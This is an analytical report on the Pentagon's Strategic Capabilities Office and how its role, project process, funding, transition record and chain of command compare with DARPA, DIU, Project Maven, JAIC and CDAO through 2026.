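# The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and Its Place Among US Military AI Organizations

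## The Strategic Capabilities Office and the five bodies it is compared with

The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) is a small office in the US Department of Defense that looks for new military uses for existing systems and near-term technology, and builds prototypes to test those uses. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, created it in August 2012. Its projects have included drone swarms and uncrewed ships, making it one of the organizations that have brought autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) into the US military. This report compares it with five others: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), Project Maven, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The department has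 had a secondary official name, the Department of War, since September 2025.

The Pentagon keeps much of SCO's work classified. What the public knows comes largely from the office's own directors, who choose what to disclose.

### Why Carter created the office

SCO's first director was William Roper, a physicist who had worked on missile defense and ran the office until February 2018. *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office Gives Deployed Military Systems New Tricks* (Pellerin, 2016) reported Roper's account of Carter's reasoning. The United States was returning to competition with Russia and China, and many of the capabilities it would need had gone dormant after the fall of the Soviet Union. Other countries had spent up to twenty years watching American forces fight in the Middle East, and had bet that they could counter what they saw. Entirely new weapons would take too long, because Roper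 wanted options at once rather than in five or ten years. He compared the job to that of a great football team using trick plays to surprise opponents who have studied its playbook.

Roper gave this explanation nearly four years after SCO's founding. By then Russia had annexed Crimea and talk of great-power rivalry was common in Washington, so his account may partly reflect hindsight. Carter gave a plainer description in a February 2016 speech, recalling that he set up SCO "to reimagine existing DOD, intelligence community and commercial systems" by giving them new roles (Pellerin, 2016, *Carter previews FY2017 defense budget request*).

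Roper called the simplest version of this "repurposing", which meant taking a system designed for one mission and making it do a completely different one. His example, which did not involve AI, was the Standard Missile-6, or SM-6, an air-defense weapon that Navy cruisers and destroyers fire at incoming ballistic and cruise missiles. SCO's idea was to adapt it to attack enemy ships at long range. This was appealing because the Navy already had the missile, the ships that launch it and the crews who know how to use it.

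Roper described two further approaches. One was to connect separate systems into a team, as with the "arsenal plane", a large aircraft that would stay back and supply weapons for fighters too small to carry many. The other was to add commercial sensing, computing and networking to military equipment. He expected the commercial approach to be the hardest for the department, because industry may be on the third generation of a product by the time the military is ready to use the first.

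For its first three and a half years, few outsiders knew that SCO existed. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes it as "previously classified" until Carter talked about it in that February 2016 speech. Mehta (2016), in *Strategic Capabilities Office Preparing for New Programs, Next Administration*, called it an "only-whispered-about" office. At the time, it had six government employees, about 20 contractors and 13 people on loan from the military and elsewhere. Roper said he had started to share a few projects to deter rivals by showing them that the United States could change quickly, but he insisted that the best projects were still "behind the door". The public examples are real projects, but officials released them partly for their effect on adversaries, and outsiders cannot check whether the hidden ones are better.

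### The office today

Jay Dryer, the current director, set out SCO's work in a talk in May 2026, the subject of DefenseScoop's *Director of Pentagon's secretive Strategic Capabilities Office lays out focus areas*. SCO now sits in the department's research-and-engineering directorate and has a budget of $1.7 billion for the year. Dryer divided its work into three portfolios:

- **Long-range fires** covers weapons for both attack and defense. "Generally, if it explodes, it is probably in this portfolio," Dryer said.
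- **Autonomy and AI** covers machines that operate with some independence, and also the human side: decision-making, and the command-and-control arrangements through which commanders direct their forces.
- **Special and enabling capabilities** covers cyber operations, electronic warfare (the contest over radar, radio and other signals), space and special operations.

An organization chart that the Strategic Capabilities Office drew up in September 2021 still shows the same three portfolios, under almost the same names. It also places field offices at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Both are combatant commands, which are joint military headquarters that direct operations in a region or for a particular function. They cover the two regions where the United States would most likely face China or Russia.

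Eight focus areas cut across the portfolios. Dryer explained them mostly in terms of "kill chains", the steps by which a military finds a target, tracks it, strikes it and checks the result. SCO tries to make American kill chains work and to break the enemy's. Precision fires and "advanced kill webs" support American kill chains, while countering adversary kill chains is a focus area of its own. Logistics includes both keeping American supplies moving under attack and interfering with the enemy's. The remaining areas are deception and surprise, cost-effective air defense, extended reach and survivability, and "novel employment and collaborative systems", which sounds the most like Roper's repurposing.

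AI is a smaller part of SCO's portfolio than its reputation for drones might suggest. Dryer's slides listed four example projects: the Ghost Fleet uncrewed ships; a hypervelocity gun for air defense; Hurt Locker, a way of launching various missiles from containers; and Pele, a nuclear power plant. Only Ghost Fleet is an autonomy project. But four examples are a poor sample of a largely secret portfolio, and the balance of the classified work could be quite different.

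### What happens after a prototype

SCO makes prototypes, which are working versions built to test whether an idea is useful before the military commits to buying it. SCO does not equip the force with them itself, so a military service such as the Navy, or some other owner, has to take over a prototype and pay to produce, field and maintain it. Pentagon officials call this handover a transition.

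The usual sign of a lasting transition is a program of record, a military program with its own approved, continuing line in the budget. Tom's Hardware, writing about one such program, says this status makes it a protected item in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, and gives it a stability from one budget to the next that experimental efforts lack. A prototype that works well can therefore still go no further if no service is willing to fund it.

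### The five other bodies

**DARPA** is by far the oldest of these bodies, founded by the department in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It funds high-risk research to show what is technically possible, often long before anyone has a weapon in mind. Roper presented SCO as a complement to DARPA. In his account, DARPA would keep producing the next generation of technology, and SCO's job was "to try to buy them some time" by getting more out of current technology.

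Carter, by then secretary of defense, opened **DIU** in Silicon Valley in 2015 under the name DIUx. It aims to bring commercial technology into the military, including from companies that would not normally sell to the Pentagon. DIU tends to start with what the market offers, whereas SCO in its early years started mostly with what the armed forces already had.

**Project Maven** initially addressed a single problem. The Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team started it in 2017 because drones over the Middle East were collecting huge amounts of footage and analysts needed help using it (Defense One, 2022). Maven applied machine learning to the video so that software could pick out objects of interest.

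**JAIC** followed in 2018 as the Pentagon's central AI office. Where Maven had one task, JAIC was to help the whole department adopt AI.

**CDAO** replaced JAIC in 2022, with a wider remit covering data as well as AI. It says its mission is to speed up the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield", which includes office administration as well as combat.

### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

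CDAO grew out of JAIC and received parts of Maven separately. Defense One called Maven "a sort of blueprint" for the department's other AI initiatives, but JAIC was not Maven's organizational successor.

CDAO's own history lists four predecessors: JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, a data-analytics program that had belonged to the Pentagon's comptroller. It does not list Maven, which had stayed with the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security throughout JAIC's existence. The department split Maven up in 2022.

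The larger share went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery and location data. According to Breaking Defense (2022), NGA was to receive Maven's geospatial AI work and responsibility for the labeled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and the platform. The rest went temporarily to CDAO. Officials told DefenseScoop (2022) that CDAO would keep developing the non-geospatial work until other owners were ready for it, and that everything would be moved by fiscal year 2025. A slow budget cycle then delayed NGA's part, and C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* dates the change of control to January 2023. "NGA Maven" became a program of record that November, as Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported.

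The name now more often refers to the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir Technologies built. It gives commanders a digital map display, and the military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo directing that the platform become a program of record by the end of September, a designation NGA's geospatial AI had received in 2023. The memo also gave the platform's contracts to the Army and moved its oversight from NGA to CDAO. This put CDAO in charge of Maven's best-known product four years after the original split.

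CDAO had the platform for only a few months before its own name changed. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On November 13, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Cameron Stanley, who heads it, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". However, the same announcement, which Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduced in substance, said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption.

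Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the renaming marked no technical milestone and that the order leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. Outside government, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The office does not claim to have one. Its new website names only two officials, Stanley and his principal deputy, while earlier versions listed more. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System. CDAO had been fairly open compared with SCO, but the two now differ less in how much they disclose about their leadership.

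### Autonomy and AI software

SCO and the Maven–JAIC–CDAO line both appear in accounts of "military AI", but they have mostly worked on different things. SCO has mainly contributed to autonomy in vehicles and weapons. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or keeping formation, without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include an uncrewed ship that holds its course and steers around other traffic, and a swarm, which is a group of drones that coordinate with one another while a person directs them as a group. None of this requires machine learning, since hand-written rules can be enough for many such tasks. Two of the five SCO projects that Carter listed in February 2016 involved autonomy: swarming autonomous vehicles and "self-driving networked boats".

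Maven, JAIC and CDAO have worked mainly on software for analysis and command. This software might mark a truck in a frame of drone video or gather reports from many sources on one map, and a person then decides what to do. Newer systems also help users act on those decisions. DefenseScoop (2026) reported Stanley as saying that users of the Maven Smart System can identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system". The ship or aircraft that makes the strike is still a separate machine, which may or may not have autonomy of its own.

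The difference affects what counts as success. CDAO can point to a million people using GenAI.mil, its generative AI service for department staff. The number of users is a sensible measure for office software but meaningless for an experimental ship, which is better judged by whether it can make a long passage without a crew and whether the Navy then buys more.

The boundary has never been strict, and it may be weakening. SCO's autonomy and AI portfolio includes command and control, which is Maven's area. CDAO, in turn, launched Swarm Forge with US Special Operations Command in 2026, a project to take new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. The department's plans still keep its drones separate from its AI software. It intends to gather its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according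 to the memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

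## How each office chooses a project, builds it and hands it over

In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sorted the Pentagon's innovation offices by what each should deliver. DARPA's task is "technology innovation", which he described as "demonstrating what is possible before adversaries know it exists". DIU's is "product innovation", which means getting the military to adopt products companies already make. SCO's is "operational capability innovation", which combines weapons and technologies with tactics to create new ways of fighting. Hegseth gave CDAO no category of its own, calling it a "horizontal enabler" that supplies AI and data infrastructure for all three.

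Projects don't always fit these categories neatly. One early SCO project, which used smartphone-class sensors to guide bombs where an enemy had jammed GPS, could easily be classed as product innovation. Still, the offices differ at each stage of a project.

| Body | Where a project starts | Who builds it | Time | Who takes it over | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | A combatant command's problem | Service program offices, with laboratories and companies | Two to four years | A military service | No service has money ready when SCO's runs out |
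| DARPA | A technical possibility | Companies, universities and laboratories | Varies, often years | Whoever can develop it further | No military user is waiting for it |
| DIU | A military need that a commercial product might meet | Companies, mainly small or new to defense | A goal of 60–90 days to make an award, then 12–24 months | The service or command that asked for it | Long-term funding, security approvals |
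| Maven in 2017 | One task, watching drone video | A small Pentagon team and contractors | Under a year to first use | Intelligence analysts | Good software in a poor workflow |
| CDAO, and JAIC before it | Needs shared across the department | Software companies and in-house engineers | As little as 45 days to award a contract | Users across the department | Unsettled ownership, as with Maven |

### Choosing a project

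SCO's directors have described opposite starting points for its projects. Roper (2016), in *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, told senators that the office's process "flows in reverse: from existing systems to operational needs". Dryer said in the May 2026 talk that DefenseScoop covered, "For us, it doesn't start with the technology." He said SCO asks what a combatant command needs, compares possible solutions from any service, and builds a prototype of the one it picks. GovConWire's *How DOD's Strategic Capabilities Office Is Taking a New Approach* reports that he had already presented this approach as one of SCO's main distinguishing features in early 2024.

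The change may be smaller than it sounds. SCO already had teams at Pacific Command and European Command in 2016. Defense Daily's *Secretive Pentagon Office Reveals New Technologies* reported Roper saying then that the combatant commands' needs determined how the office divided its money among the services. But Roper also saw a benefit in starting from hardware. The size, weight and power of an existing system limit what a team can try, and he thought these limits gave SCO a clear reason to end a project that was making no progress. Dryer's approach allows a wider range of projects. Looking for new uses for a weapon seems unlikely to have led to Pele, SCO's nuclear power plant.

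Either way, the office takes on few projects. Roper aimed for five or six new options in each budget cycle. In 2024, Dryer spoke of about six major efforts a year, with some 220 staff, including contractors.

SCO's clearest advantage at this stage is that it belongs to no single service. For its MALD-X project, it took an Air Force decoy that fighters launch ahead of an attack and added a Navy-developed payload module containing an Air Force jammer. SCO hoped to launch the modified decoy from Navy aircraft. Neither service had an obvious reason to build that combination by itself.

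Like SCO, DIU starts with a military problem, but it looks to the commercial market for the answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). A service or command brings DIU a problem, and DIU checks that a commercial market exists to address it before asking companies for proposals. In one case, the Air Force and other agencies wanted to use commercial data to detect GPS disruptions. DIU worked with them and found several companies that analyze location data, many of which had never worked for the government.

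Of these offices, DARPA least needs a customer when it starts a project. The Department of War's research-and-development budget, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), reflects this. It groups spending by stage, and apart from management costs, DARPA's own account falls entirely within the three earliest stages: basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The line that appears to fund SCO is one stage later, among prototypes. DARPA can therefore pursue ideas that no service has asked for, at the risk that no service will want the result.

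### Building and paying for it

SCO does little of the building itself. According to Roper, it paid for prototypes inside the service program offices that already managed the systems. This let a small staff run many projects at once, and the people who might later take over a system were involved from the start. Government laboratories built the first projectiles for the hypervelocity gun and then passed the work to industry. Dryer has since put more emphasis on developing tactics alongside the hardware, and SCO has gained its own contracting authority.

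DIU uses a faster buying process that it calls a commercial solutions opening. Companies respond to a problem statement, usually with a document of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides. DIU invites the best candidates to pitch and then negotiates an agreement that is largely exempt from the usual federal procurement rules. It aims to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal. GAO found that 85 percent of awards from fiscal years 2016 through 2023 missed the 90-day goal, averaging about 172 days. DIU kept the target as an ideal.

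The two offices also differ in who pays. Roper said SCO's prototypes drew on money from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so a service could see an idea tested without paying most of the cost. At DIU, more than 90 percent of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to prototypes through 2023 came from the services and commands that wanted them. Spending their own money gives these partners a stronger reason to see a project through.

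The 2027 budget documents allow a rough comparison of the offices' funding. They do not identify SCO's main budget line, but one called "Advanced Innovative Technologies" has $1.77 billion for fiscal year 2026, close to the $1.7 billion that Dryer gave.

| Office | FY2026 total | Part from the 2025 reconciliation law | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.79 billion | $0.47 billion | $5.04 billion |
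| DIU (three lines added together) | $2.65 billion | $2.22 billion | $0.96 billion |
| SCO (probable main line) | $1.77 billion | $1.00 billion | $2.63 billion |

The reconciliation law, also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, distorts the 2026 figures. It supplied more than half of SCO's money and most of DIU's, including funds for a large drone-buying program. DIU's budget therefore looks bigger than SCO's in 2026, but the 2027 request would give SCO more than twice as much as DIU. A separate fund also gives SCO, by name, $350 million in 2026 for Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield.

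CDAO's total funding cannot be worked out from the same documents. One research budget line in its name fell from $330 million in 2025 to $14 million in 2026. That is far too little to cover an office that runs software for more than a million people, so most of its money must be listed under other headings.

### Handing it over

"The transition occurs when our money runs out," Roper told Defense Daily. "That's when the service needs to take it." SCO's projects are therefore vulnerable at a predictable point, when the office's funding for them ends.

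DIU has the same difficulty even though its partners pay from the start. It completed two prototypes of a small undersea vehicle for the Navy in 2019, but the Navy did not give one of them a production contract until 2023, and the other was still waiting for one. DIU officials told GAO that even when a prototype works well, the program office can struggle to find long-term funding for it. DIU's director told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026) that commercial products also often get stuck waiting for permission to run on military networks, or for access to classified facilities and test sites.

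Hegseth acknowledges in his memo that central offices cannot solve this alone, since "program offices own the last mile". Starting with the fiscal year 2028 budget, he requires each portfolio acquisition executive, an official who oversees a group of related weapons programs, to set aside money for inserting new capabilities. That money could pay for adding SCO's successful prototypes to those programs, if the executives choose to spend it that way.

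### Why the handover rates do not compare

SCO said the services had accepted all six technologies it had offered them and had made them programs of record, according to Federal News Network's *Recently declassified Pentagon weapons office*. The article is undated but almost certainly dates from 2017, because it describes SCO's existence as classified "until last year" and Carter revealed the office in February 2016. Roper told a Senate committee that when the office could demonstrate a concept, the services had "taken them from us every single time".

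The number six goes back at least to April 2016, when Roper testified that SCO had 15 projects containing 23 capabilities. He said six would transition by the end of the year and none had failed to do so yet. Asked which six, he named only the anti-ship SM-6 and said the rest were classified. In his written testimony, he mentioned a second handover, of an anti-ship option for the Tomahawk cruise missile that had entered the Navy's 2017 budget. He did not say whether it was one of the six.

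DIU's rate looks much lower. It made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 through 2023 and reported that 62 had led to production. GAO's summary gives the success rate as 51 percent of completed prototypes, but the body of its report gives it as 51 percent of *projects* with at least one completed prototype. One cybersecurity project had four prototypes, three of which led to production awards. It would count as one success in a count of projects, but as three successes and one failure in a count of prototypes.

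The two rates also leave out different things. SCO's covers only the technologies it had finished and offered to a service. Another 28 projects were still under way, and including them would make the rate six out of 34, or 18 percent. Likewise, DIU's 62 successes out of 450 awards come to 14 percent. These lower figures are unfair to both offices because unfinished work may still succeed, but they show how much each rate depends on its denominator.

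The offices also count different events as success. SCO counted acceptance as a program of record, whereas DIU counted a production award, which may not lead to a lasting budget line. Neither rate measures whether the technology reached troops, which West told Congress is "the only measure of transition that matters."

Both offices reported their own figures, but DIU's is better supported because GAO analyzed the award data and examined six DIU projects in detail. Nobody outside government can do the same for SCO's six projects, most of which officials have never named.

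Even a fair comparison would not show which office was doing better. DIU officials thought a rate of about half reflected a reasonable amount of risk, and an office could reach 100 percent by choosing only projects the services already wanted. Roper answered that SCO took its risks earlier: "You want your failures to occur in prototyping." That is sensible, but his perfect record counted only projects that had already been demonstrated successfully, so it left those failures out.

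### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Maven, by contrast, started with one small task and grew as people used the software. At first the aim was to detect 38 classes of objects in the video, according to a Department of War article on the project's start. The original team had six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its software was soon in use against the Islamic State.

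In *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that the team had guessed software could search the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. The guess was "correct but insufficient", he wrote, because analysts were still moving between eight disconnected screens and pasting their findings into PowerPoint. Maven then placed engineers alongside users to study how they worked, and built tools around the decisions they had to make. By Stanley's account, this is how a video-analysis project became the Maven Smart System.

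Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). European Command has worked with CDAO on a version to replace its older shared map of operations.

In his testimony, Stanley also claimed that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The number of users, he said, had quadrupled to more than 50,000.

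The growth in users is the easiest of these claims to accept, since software of this kind normally records who logs in. The others are harder to interpret because Stanley did not define the tasks he gave times for, and "seconds" and "hours" presumably refer to different ones. He also did not estimate how many targets US forces would have struck without the software, or how often its output was wrong. He is a former chief of Project Maven and was presenting his office's work to the committee that oversees it, so the figures are best read as the Pentagon's case for the system.

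Maven was popular, but it still had the usual trouble with handovers. When the department was dividing up the project in 2022, an official blamed Congress for delaying the move, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. Stanley has mixed feelings about program-of-record status, which SCO's prototypes need. In the same testimony to Congress that described plans to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, he said that traditional programs of record "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed". CDAO has launched seven "pacesetting projects" that are supposed to keep some of Maven's early speed.

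### Coordination and the charge of duplication

SCO was working on AI software before Maven existed. In April 2016 it released a test version of iCOP, a display that used data analytics and deep learning to follow news, propaganda and public sentiment. SCO had built it with Pacific Command and the Marine Corps. The AI offices later did similar work, but there is little evidence of a formal link between them and SCO.

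Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created the Maven team through the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Whether he gave SCO any part in it is unconfirmed.

According to ExecutiveGov, JAIC's founding memo of June 2018 more broadly required the services and other Pentagon agencies to coordinate any AI project worth more than $15 million a year with the department's chief information officer, to whom JAIC reported. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as oversight of "almost all" service and defense agency AI efforts. SCO's larger AI projects may well have qualified, though a boat that steers by hand-written rules might not have counted as AI. There is no confirmed record that the memo named SCO or that SCO submitted a project.

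The January 2026 memo gives CDAO a clearer reason to work with SCO, because CDAO's role as an enabler extends to all three kinds of innovation. But the memo does not specify a procedure for the two offices to work together. Stanley's testimony four months later described joint work with DARPA, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and several combatant commands, without mentioning SCO. Secrecy could explain the omission as easily as a lack of contact could.

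A column in The Cipher Brief (2026) argued that SCO, DIU, CDAO and DARPA coordinated poorly and each built up its own portfolio, leaving troops with "four nearly-identical autonomy stacks that didn't talk to each other". An autonomy stack is the set of programs that lets a machine sense its surroundings, plan and act. If the charge is right, the department paid for nearly the same software four times and made its drones harder to use together.

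The column does not name the four stacks or give evidence that they are alike. It also attributes a line about a "loose federation" to Hegseth's memo, but that line is not in the memo. Hegseth did call the innovation offices "a tangle of overlapping organizations" and write that several of them "fight for the same mission", which lends the complaint some support. The offices' work visibly overlaps in software for directing groups of drones. DIU helped launch a $100 million prize competition in 2025 for ways to task and coordinate autonomous systems, and CDAO now has its own swarm project.

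Offices with overlapping missions do not necessarily build duplicate software, though, and some repetition can be deliberate. DIU often funds several companies to try different approaches to the same problem, and made nine awards for a single space communications project. Systems that cannot exchange data would be a greater waste, but the column gives no example of those either. The charge is plausible but unproven, and it is hardest to test for SCO because so much of the office's software is secret. The Pentagon's own reviewers are better placed to test it, and Hegseth ordered annual reviews of each office's portfolio, with the first due by early July 2026.

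## Who the office answers to, from the planned move to DARPA to the 2026 consolidation

SCO relies on the services to help build its prototypes and then take them over, but its director cannot order the Navy or the Air Force to do either. The deputy secretary of defense has far more leverage because the deputy's management group reviews the services' research budgets. A director who reports to the deputy can raise a stalled project with the deputy directly, without first having to convince several levels of officials that the problem is worth raising.

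A long chain also takes time. SCO tries to get new capabilities to troops within two to five years, so waiting a few months for approvals matters more to it than it would to a ten-year research program. It is hard to tell how much the chain has slowed SCO, because the people who argued about it in public relied on their experience rather than on records of how long approvals took.

| When | SCO's superior | What brought this about |
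|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Carter, probably as deputy secretary | Carter created the office |
| From 2015 | Carter, as secretary | Carter's promotion |
| 2018 | The under secretary for research and engineering | A reorganization of the Pentagon's acquisition office |
| 2019 plan | DARPA's director | A proposal that Congress blocked |
| From December 2019 | The deputy secretary | Section 233 of the 2020 defense authorization act |
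| January 2025 | The deputy secretary, with SCO's director as a separate principal staff assistant | An internal Pentagon designation |
| January 2026 | The CTO for supervision, the deputy secretary by law | Hegseth's memo |

### From Carter to the research office

According to C4ISRNET, Carter created SCO while he was deputy secretary of defense and had it report directly to him once he became secretary. *Hill To Griffin*, a December 2019 Breaking Defense article, describes him as already secretary when he created the office in 2012 and ordered it to report directly to him, but he was still deputy that year. The office probably reported to him as deputy too, which would explain why a congressional staffer told Breaking Defense in 2019 that putting SCO under the deputy secretary was "sort of going back to its origins". It is unclear who supervised the office between Carter's two jobs, from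 December 2013 to February 2015.

SCO continued to report directly to the secretary for about a year after Carter left. In February 2018, the department split its acquisition office in two and put one half, research and engineering, under a new under secretary, former NASA administrator Mike Griffin, who would also be the department's chief technology officer (CTO). Roper left SCO that month, and the department then moved the office under Griffin. In August, Griffin's longtime associate Chris Shank became SCO's director.

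### The plan to put SCO inside DARPA

By May 2019 Griffin wanted to move SCO again, this time into DARPA, which he also oversaw. He defended the plan to reporters that August. He and his deputy, Lisa Porter, had been acting as "peer reviewers" for dozens of individual programs in SCO's $1.4 billion portfolio. "We were out of time," he said, and the work "wasn't getting from us the attention that it needs." DARPA already had people to manage projects and a system for reviewing them, so the move would spare him from hiring many more staff or adding a layer of management. Griffin said he was "a fan of the SCO model" and was only looking for the cheapest way to supervise it.

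The Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command sent Griffin memos opposing the move to DARPA. Breaking Defense quoted two of them. The Joint Staff wrote that SCO and DARPA "address distinctly different problem sets" and that it was unclear how DARPA would carry out both missions. Lt. Gen. James Slife, the vice commander of Special Operations Command, objected that DARPA worked on very hard problems without a user's requirement and on an "ill-defined timeline". He wrote that SCO, by contrast, focused on fielding something within a few years.

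These commands had a stake in the outcome because SCO existed partly to solve their problems and had teams at two of their headquarters. But that also put them in a good position to judge whether the office was useful. Their memos make it harder to dismiss the dispute as Washington officials protecting their own authority.

SCO's supporters in Congress worried mainly about delay. Under Griffin's plan, SCO's director would have reported to DARPA's director, who reported to Porter, who reported to Griffin, who reported to the secretary. News reports described this as "four levels down". The plan would have put three officials between SCO and the secretary, where in early 2018 there had been none.

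Griffin's complaint about his workload was serious. Access to a senior official is of little use if that official has no time to examine the work, and even the Senate committee that opposed the transfer doubted the merit of some SCO projects. But his solution avoided adding a layer of management to the Pentagon as a whole by adding layers above SCO. It also assumed that DARPA's reviewers, who were used to judging whether a technology could work, would be equally good at judging whether a modified missile was worth having in three years. Hiring more reviewers for SCO would have addressed his complaint without that risk, but he did not want the extra staff.

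### Shank's departure

Shank left in June 2019, ten months after taking over. Breaking Defense presented his departure as a resignation on principle and quoted him saying that "my integrity and belief in SCO's mission" mattered more than his friendship with Griffin. The same article reported that Griffin had called him in on a Friday, told him about the transfer and asked him to resign.

Griffin described it as a matter of discipline. He said Shank had first supported the move, then changed his mind and given Congress a "pre-decisional package" (internal papers about a decision the department had not yet made), which Griffin called "just not allowed." C4ISRNET understood from Griffin's remarks that the package opposed Griffin's plan, and that Shank had gone around him to deliver it to Congress and the acting defense secretary.

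In both versions, Shank opposed the transfer at the end, and there is no serious doubt that Griffin asked him to resign. The versions differ over whether Griffin removed him for his opinion or for the way he pursued it. In his quoted remark, Shank does not address the charge that he went around his boss.

Griffin's choice of a temporary replacement did little to calm the opposition. On June 18, two working days after asking Shank to resign, he put David Honey, a senior DARPA official, in charge of SCO. Sherman (2019) wrote in *Griffin taps senior DARPA official as interim SCO director* that the appointment appeared to pave the way for the merger.

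### Congress puts the deputy secretary in charge

Griffin said he had offered to brief four congressional committees, that only one had accepted, and that its members "were fine with it". But Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, added language to the annual defense authorization bill that would bar the move until 30 days after the secretary sent Congress a detailed plan. The Senate committee added similar language.

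Congress probably turned against the plan before Shank's removal. Breaking Defense, writing within days of his departure, dated Thornberry's amendment to the Wednesday before Griffin asked Shank to resign. C4ISRNET later described lawmakers as stepping in after Shank left, but the earlier report is more likely to have the order right.

The final act did more than delay Griffin's planned move. Section 233 took SCO away from him and put it under the deputy secretary, then David Norquist. It also set up a team from across the department to make the office more efficient and effective. GAO has since noted that the same act removed language that had given Griffin's office authority over the allocation of research and engineering resources.

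Because section 233 is law, a later secretary could not undo it with a memo. On January 6, 2025, two weeks before the end of the Biden administration, the department further strengthened SCO's position by making its director a separate principal staff assistant, a senior official who reports directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. That status rested only on an internal document and lasted almost exactly a year.

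### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth revoked the designation in the January 9, 2026, Department of War memo that sorted the innovation offices by what each should deliver. The memo made the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, the department's "sole" CTO and put him in charge of six organizations: SCO, DIU, DARPA, CDAO, the Test Resource Management Center and the Office of Strategic Capital. Michael began supervising SCO as soon as Hegseth signed the memo. SCO thus returned to the under secretary's control, which it had left in 2019, but this time it would remain separate from DARPA.

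Hegseth argued that the old arrangement had spread authority so widely that nobody was accountable. He replaced three coordinating bodies with a single CTO Action Group under Michael. Having one person over all six organizations should make it easier to stop duplicate projects or to get DARPA's research and CDAO's software into an SCO prototype.

In the memo, Hegseth also wrote that SCO and DIU succeed because they are "small, fast, and focused", and he ordered steps to make both field activities, a legal category for organizations that serve the whole department. He said this would "lock in" their way of working and give them lasting authorities. Michael first had to prepare a package for Hegseth's decision, and the department then had to certify the change to Congress.

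Under the memo, Michael supervises SCO's administration, resources and integration with the rest of the department, but "subject to" the authority that section 233 gives the deputy secretary. SCO's director is to coordinate with both men on strategy, money and projects. Michael's assistant secretary for mission capabilities leads policy for the kind of work SCO does and helps with the annual review of the office. The deputy secretary would formally prevail in a disagreement, but a director who challenged Michael would be appealing to leaders who had just put Michael in charge. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* described Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, as "unlikely to be sympathetic".

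Two former directors of JAIC doubted that the new structure would work as planned. Jack Shanahan, who founded it, told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasoning behind the alignment but was cynical about how the Pentagon would carry it out. He saw a "blurring of lines" between the CTO and DIU, SCO and CDAO, and predicted friction. He also asked where a company with a good idea should now go. Michael Groen, his successor, agreed and said he would celebrate when the department could "stop writing org charts and start writing code".

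The memo answers Shanahan's question about companies by saying that those with a finished product should go to DIU and those that want to work on a military problem should go to the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, another part of the CTO's organization. His point about blurred lines is harder to answer, at least for SCO, because its director now has two superiors and must also deal with an assistant secretary. Neither man offered evidence beyond his own experience, but both had run a new central office that depended on the services' cooperation.

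Michael could also fall behind on SCO's projects, as Griffin and one deputy did, because he has six organizations to oversee. He has more senior help than Griffin had, since the department gave the research office three assistant secretaries in 2023. But if they do most of the reviewing, SCO will again have an extra layer above it, which its supporters feared in 2019.

### What the CTO cannot make the services do

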